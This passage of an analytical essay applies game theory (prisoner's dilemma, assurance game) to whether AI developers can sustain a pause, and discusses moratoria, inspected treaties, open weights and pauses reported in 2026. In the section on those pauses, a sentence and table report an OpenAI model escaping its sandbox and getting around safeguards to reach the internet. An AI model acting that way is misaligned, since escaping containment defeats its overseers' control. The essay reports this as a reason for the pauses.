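| **A pauses** | 60, 60 | 8, 80 |
| **A races** | 80, 8 | 35, 35 |

A does better by racing whether B pauses (80 rather than 60) or races (35 rather than 8). The same is true for B, so both race and get 35, although both would prefer the 60 from a joint pause. A promise to pause isn't enough to escape this prisoner's dilemma, because each developer would gain by breaking the promise.

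With p at 30%, the payoffs change:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 60, 60 | −16, 40 |
| **A races** | 40, −16 | 5, 5 |

Racing is still better if a rival races, but pausing is now better if the rival pauses. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each player will cooperate if it is sure enough that the other will. Neither player gains by breaking a joint pause, so the remaining problem is getting each to trust that the other will pause.

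The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game at a risk of 20%, where racing alone is worth exactly as much as a joint pause. The relevant risk is the one the developers believe in, and the threshold depends on how much of the loss they expect to bear. If a company counts only a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises to 36%. At a risk of 30%, two governments that count the whole loss could therefore be in an assurance game while the companies they regulate are still in a prisoner's dilemma.

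Even in an assurance game, each developer needs a certain confidence that the other will pause:

| Risk of catastrophe if anyone races | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 10% | No confidence is enough |
| 25% | 69% |
| 30% | 51% |
| 50% | 20% |

A pause is much harder to achieve with more rivals. If a single defector among five rivals would spoil the pause, a developer that needs to be 51% confident that all five will keep their word must be about 87% confident in each one. Persuading developers that the danger is greater, or that their rivals will keep their word, can therefore be enough to make a pause possible.

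These payoffs assume that a second racer adds no danger. If competition led both developers to cut corners and so raised the risk, a lone pause could also be worthwhile. For example, when the risk of disaster is 30% with only B racing, A should pause if joining in would raise it above 44%. Near-certain disaster doesn't favour a lone pause in the same way, because a developer that expects its rival to destroy everyone anyway hardly changes the outcome by stopping.

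All of this also assumes that both players prefer a joint pause to a joint race, which Amodei may not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. A pause that everyone observed would remove only the first reason. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore asks him whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. If Amodei's answer is no, better verification wouldn't change his mind. In the first table, he would then value a joint pause at less than 35, and the race would not be a dilemma.

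Developers face a similar game over publishing weights. Each may want to publish to attract users while preferring that nobody did, and most of the harm falls on other people. Cheating on an agreement not to publish is much easier to detect than cheating on a pause, because a training run can be secret. But other developers find out only when it is too late to stop the release. The agreement therefore has to deter developers with penalties, whereas inspectors who discover a secret training run may be able to stop it before it finishes.

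### A leader that spends its lead

In the simplest kind of pause, a developer that is ahead stops for a while, without any agreement from rivals, and is still ahead when it resumes. Bostrom considers this relatively attractive because it requires no new regulator and is unlikely to last forever. He adds that if the reasons for caution are strong and clear, a rival that catches up might agree to stop too. The weakness is that leads are short. He puts them at a small number of months and finds it unclear who is ahead.

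Whether the leading developer should pause depends on how much of its lead it would lose and how much safer it is than its rivals. A comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) supposes, for illustration, an 80% chance that things go well if the careful developer reaches advanced AI first and a 60% chance if someone else does. The commenter concludes that pausing while rivals continue is then a bad bet.

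Suppose the careful developer has a 60% chance of finishing first, and the risk is 20% if it does and 40% if a rival does. The total risk is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 40% = 28%. If a pause cuts the developer's chance of finishing first to 40% without making its system safer, the total risk rises to 32%. The pause would have to halve the developer's own risk, from 20% to 10%, to bring the total back to 28%. But if the pause reduces its chance of finishing first only to 55%, it needs to cut its own risk only to about 18%. Short pauses by a developer with a comfortable lead are therefore much easier to justify than long ones by a developer in a close race.

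The argument for continuing is open to abuse, since every developer can believe that it is the careful one. If two equally careful companies each think the other is twice as dangerous, both will refuse to pause because of a false belief. This is another form of the unilateralist's curse, and an outside judgment of which company is safer would help.

Amodei thinks a careful leader can also change how its rivals behave. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice, tells recruits to mention it to the companies they turned down, and finds those companies become more interested in it. He accepts that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices, which is a poor exchange if even the best practices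 are far from adequate.

### A national moratorium

A government can stop every developer on its territory at once, so that none falls behind a domestic rival by pausing, but this doesn't by itself stop companies abroad. Bostrom warns that development may continue elsewhere, driven underground or towards less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. This problem is especially serious for open weights, because a country that bans its own companies from publishing a dangerous model gets little protection if its residents can download a foreign one.

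People who want to slow AI development reply that a country can limit what foreign rivals do. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while it seeks an agreement with China. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly when judged by whether China would push the frontier much further by itself. This reply is plausible but untested, because nobody has measured how fast followers would advance without leaders to learn from.

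Another danger is militarisation. Bostrom expects a moratorium that exempts national security to shift work from companies to armed forces, where there would be less transparency and more interest in destructive uses. He also mentions a greater risk of AI-assisted coups and possibly less competent safety work. A legislature could refuse the exemption, but few governments would bind their own armed forces while a rival's remained free. This is one of the better arguments for a treaty rather than a national ban.

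A moratorium could also produce what Bostrom calls safety theatre, in which compliance work takes up researchers' time and useful applications slow down while the main danger remains. He suggests that a campaign for a pause could provoke organised opposition, with AI companies and officials playing down the risks and pushing safety researchers aside.

A government could allow development whenever developers meet a safety standard, instead of banning it outright. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory, but that officials would struggle to write precise enough criteria. Amodei proposes this approach for US law. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants the authorities to be able to block the training or deployment of a model that lacks safeguards appropriate to its abilities. Developers would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before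 using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and regulators could extend the wait. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human involvement.

Mandatory waits of this kind would help with the prisoner's dilemma among companies in the same country. A company that waited 60 days would not lose its lead over domestic competitors, because they would have to wait too.

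### A treaty with inspections

Only an international agreement could cover every developer able to break a pause. Bostrom thinks a treaty covering all new frontier systems, with effective verification, might avoid some of the militarisation that comes from national exemptions. Yudkowsky and Soares want a similar enforced ban that also covers computing infrastructure and research on better algorithms.

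The most obvious way for a treaty to fail is cheating. A signatory could run a covert programme, or wrongly accuse another of having one and start a conflict. Under the payoffs above, with the risk of catastrophe at 10%, a state that cheats gets 80 if nobody notices, but only 35 if inspectors catch it early enough for the other side to resume. If the probability of being caught in time is v, cheating is worth 80 − 45v, which is less than the 60 from complying when v is above 44%. Imperfect inspections can therefore make a pause stable even for states that think the risk is low, but they have to work quickly, because a cheater that gets far ahead before anyone notices still gets 80.

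Arms control treaties have both succeeded and failed. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of a missile plant in each other's country for 13 years. The 1972 convention on biological weapons included no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it with a very large secret programme. Advocates of an AI treaty argue that AI training would be easier to monitor than biological weapons, as missiles were, because it needs huge numbers of specialised chips from very few manufacturers, in data centres that use a great deal of electricity.

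The comparison is weaker for small training runs. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations. GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took around 20 times as many. The draft would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to keep that hardware in monitored facilities. Such strict limits leave less room for covert progress, but they extend inspections to universities and fairly small companies.

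Bostrom fears that the institutions needed to enforce a pause could push the world in a totalitarian direction, and that a tightly enforced global ban would leave nowhere for development to continue if it lasted too long. Treaty advocates can reply that monitoring large clusters of chips doesn't require monitoring what ordinary people do with their computers. That reply is good for a short pause but gets weaker over time, because better algorithms would let people train dangerous models with fewer chips, and the regime would have to inspect smaller and smaller facilities to stay effective.

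Bostrom describes a more limited agreement that avoids much of this. If American and Chinese projects were level and close to building dangerous systems, the two governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centres were idle. It is easier to verify that a data centre is idle than that it is only serving customers, because many of the same chips can train models. A short, complete shutdown of a few sites may therefore be easier to check than a longer pause that lets normal business continue, though it would be more expensive per week.

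A treaty on training would not control open weights unless it explicitly covered them. Developers could stop training and still publish all their existing models, giving strong models to groups that had not signed the treaty. Inspectors also could not recover copies downloaded before the treaty began. Someone who expects governments to negotiate a pause within a few years therefore has another reason to oppose publishing the strongest models now.

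### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, two leading developers voluntarily stopped some of their most advanced training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI stopped again in September. Anthropic's delay made headlines on November 30, when Amodei described it in his essay.

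| Period | Developer | What stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Frontier training | A model escaped its sandbox |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model got around safeguards and reached the internet |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei, but a higher standard of security and alignment |

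Accounts differed on what Anthropic had paused. A CNN story carried by Scripps News opened with a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The passage of Amodei's essay that StanislavKrym reproduces instead describes a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model, which Anthropic moved from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, mentions both the training delay and a hold on the general release of some newer models until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, so it hadn't stopped all releases.

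Smaller-scale research continued, so the delay also did not completely halt work on more capable models. But Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was moving over 100 technical employees from that work to areas such as alignment. The timing models above suggest that this reassignment matters a great deal, since a pause without additional safety work achieves little.

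Neither company has quantified what it lost by pausing. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Tech Trenches reports that he also said Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

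Investors' reactions don't reveal the cost of the delay either. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, by Tech Trenches' account, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Anthropic had also already disclosed in its October 26 prospectus that it was delaying a new base model by more than a month, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

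Tech Trenches' main complaint is that outsiders can't check the pause. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company alone decides when its security is good enough to resume. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. There is some reason to believe that a delay occurred. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as Tech Trenches acknowledges, and another commenter expects that an employee would expose a fake pause. Neither point shows how much the delay slowed Anthropic down.

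For a rival deciding whether to pause as well, this uncertainty is the trust problem of the assurance game. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement published the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit.

### Did rivals follow?

The 2026 pauses look like separate decisions made close together. In September, Altman told employees that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI's pause later that month followed a security failure of its own. Anthropic's delay began afterwards, but Amodei attributes it to Anthropic's standards, not OpenAI's example.

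On November 30, OpenAI responded to the same concerns by proposing that the whole industry share limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass successive capability thresholds. One possible measure of capability is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would have. It also reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures, and that OpenAI's chief scientist concedes such figures are hard to compare between laboratories. If rivals can't measure a threshold in the same way, it would do little to build the confidence that a joint pause requires.

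Rivals have followed each other more readily on less demanding measures. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, independent experts with access similar to that of employees, and OpenAI made the same promise. This is reasonable evidence for Amodei's Race to the Top. But Mowshowitz finds that neither company has given evaluators everything it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. With full access, evaluators could confirm to other developers that a training run had stopped, so they would help with coordination as well as safety.

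Open-weight releases continued throughout, with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November and Amazon's Ergo the day after Amodei's essay appeared. Both companies must have prepared these releases well in advance, so the dates are weak evidence of how they would respond to a longer pause by the leading developers. But the releases show that a delay at one or two closed laboratories does not stop other companies from publishing weights.

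### Would American rules reach Chinese weights?

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a rule that covers only American developers would leave much of c unchanged. In the two-period example, suppose an American rival has a 10% chance of publishing and a Chinese rival, independently, has a 30% chance. Then c is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37%. A perfectly effective American ban would reduce c only to 30%, still well above the limit of one-sixth. An agreement that cut the Chinese probability to 5% would reduce c to about 15% even without the American ban, just low enough to make waiting better.

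The US government's CAISI has tested two foreign models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. But testing weights that are already public can only warn defenders. Testing can prevent a release only if testers get access to the model beforehand and the developer is willing, or legally obliged, to act on the results. American law could require tests before companies in the United States host or sell a foreign model. That would reduce ordinary business use more than deliberate misuse, because an attacker could still download the weights from abroad.

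Chinese developers might accept tests before release for their own reasons, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, and China's government has as much reason as any other to fear an engineered pandemic or attacks on its own companies. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up an incident hotline with China and encourage further cooperation. A hotline helps after something has gone wrong, but reducing c would take an agreement about which models are too dangerous to publish, with tests both governments trust.
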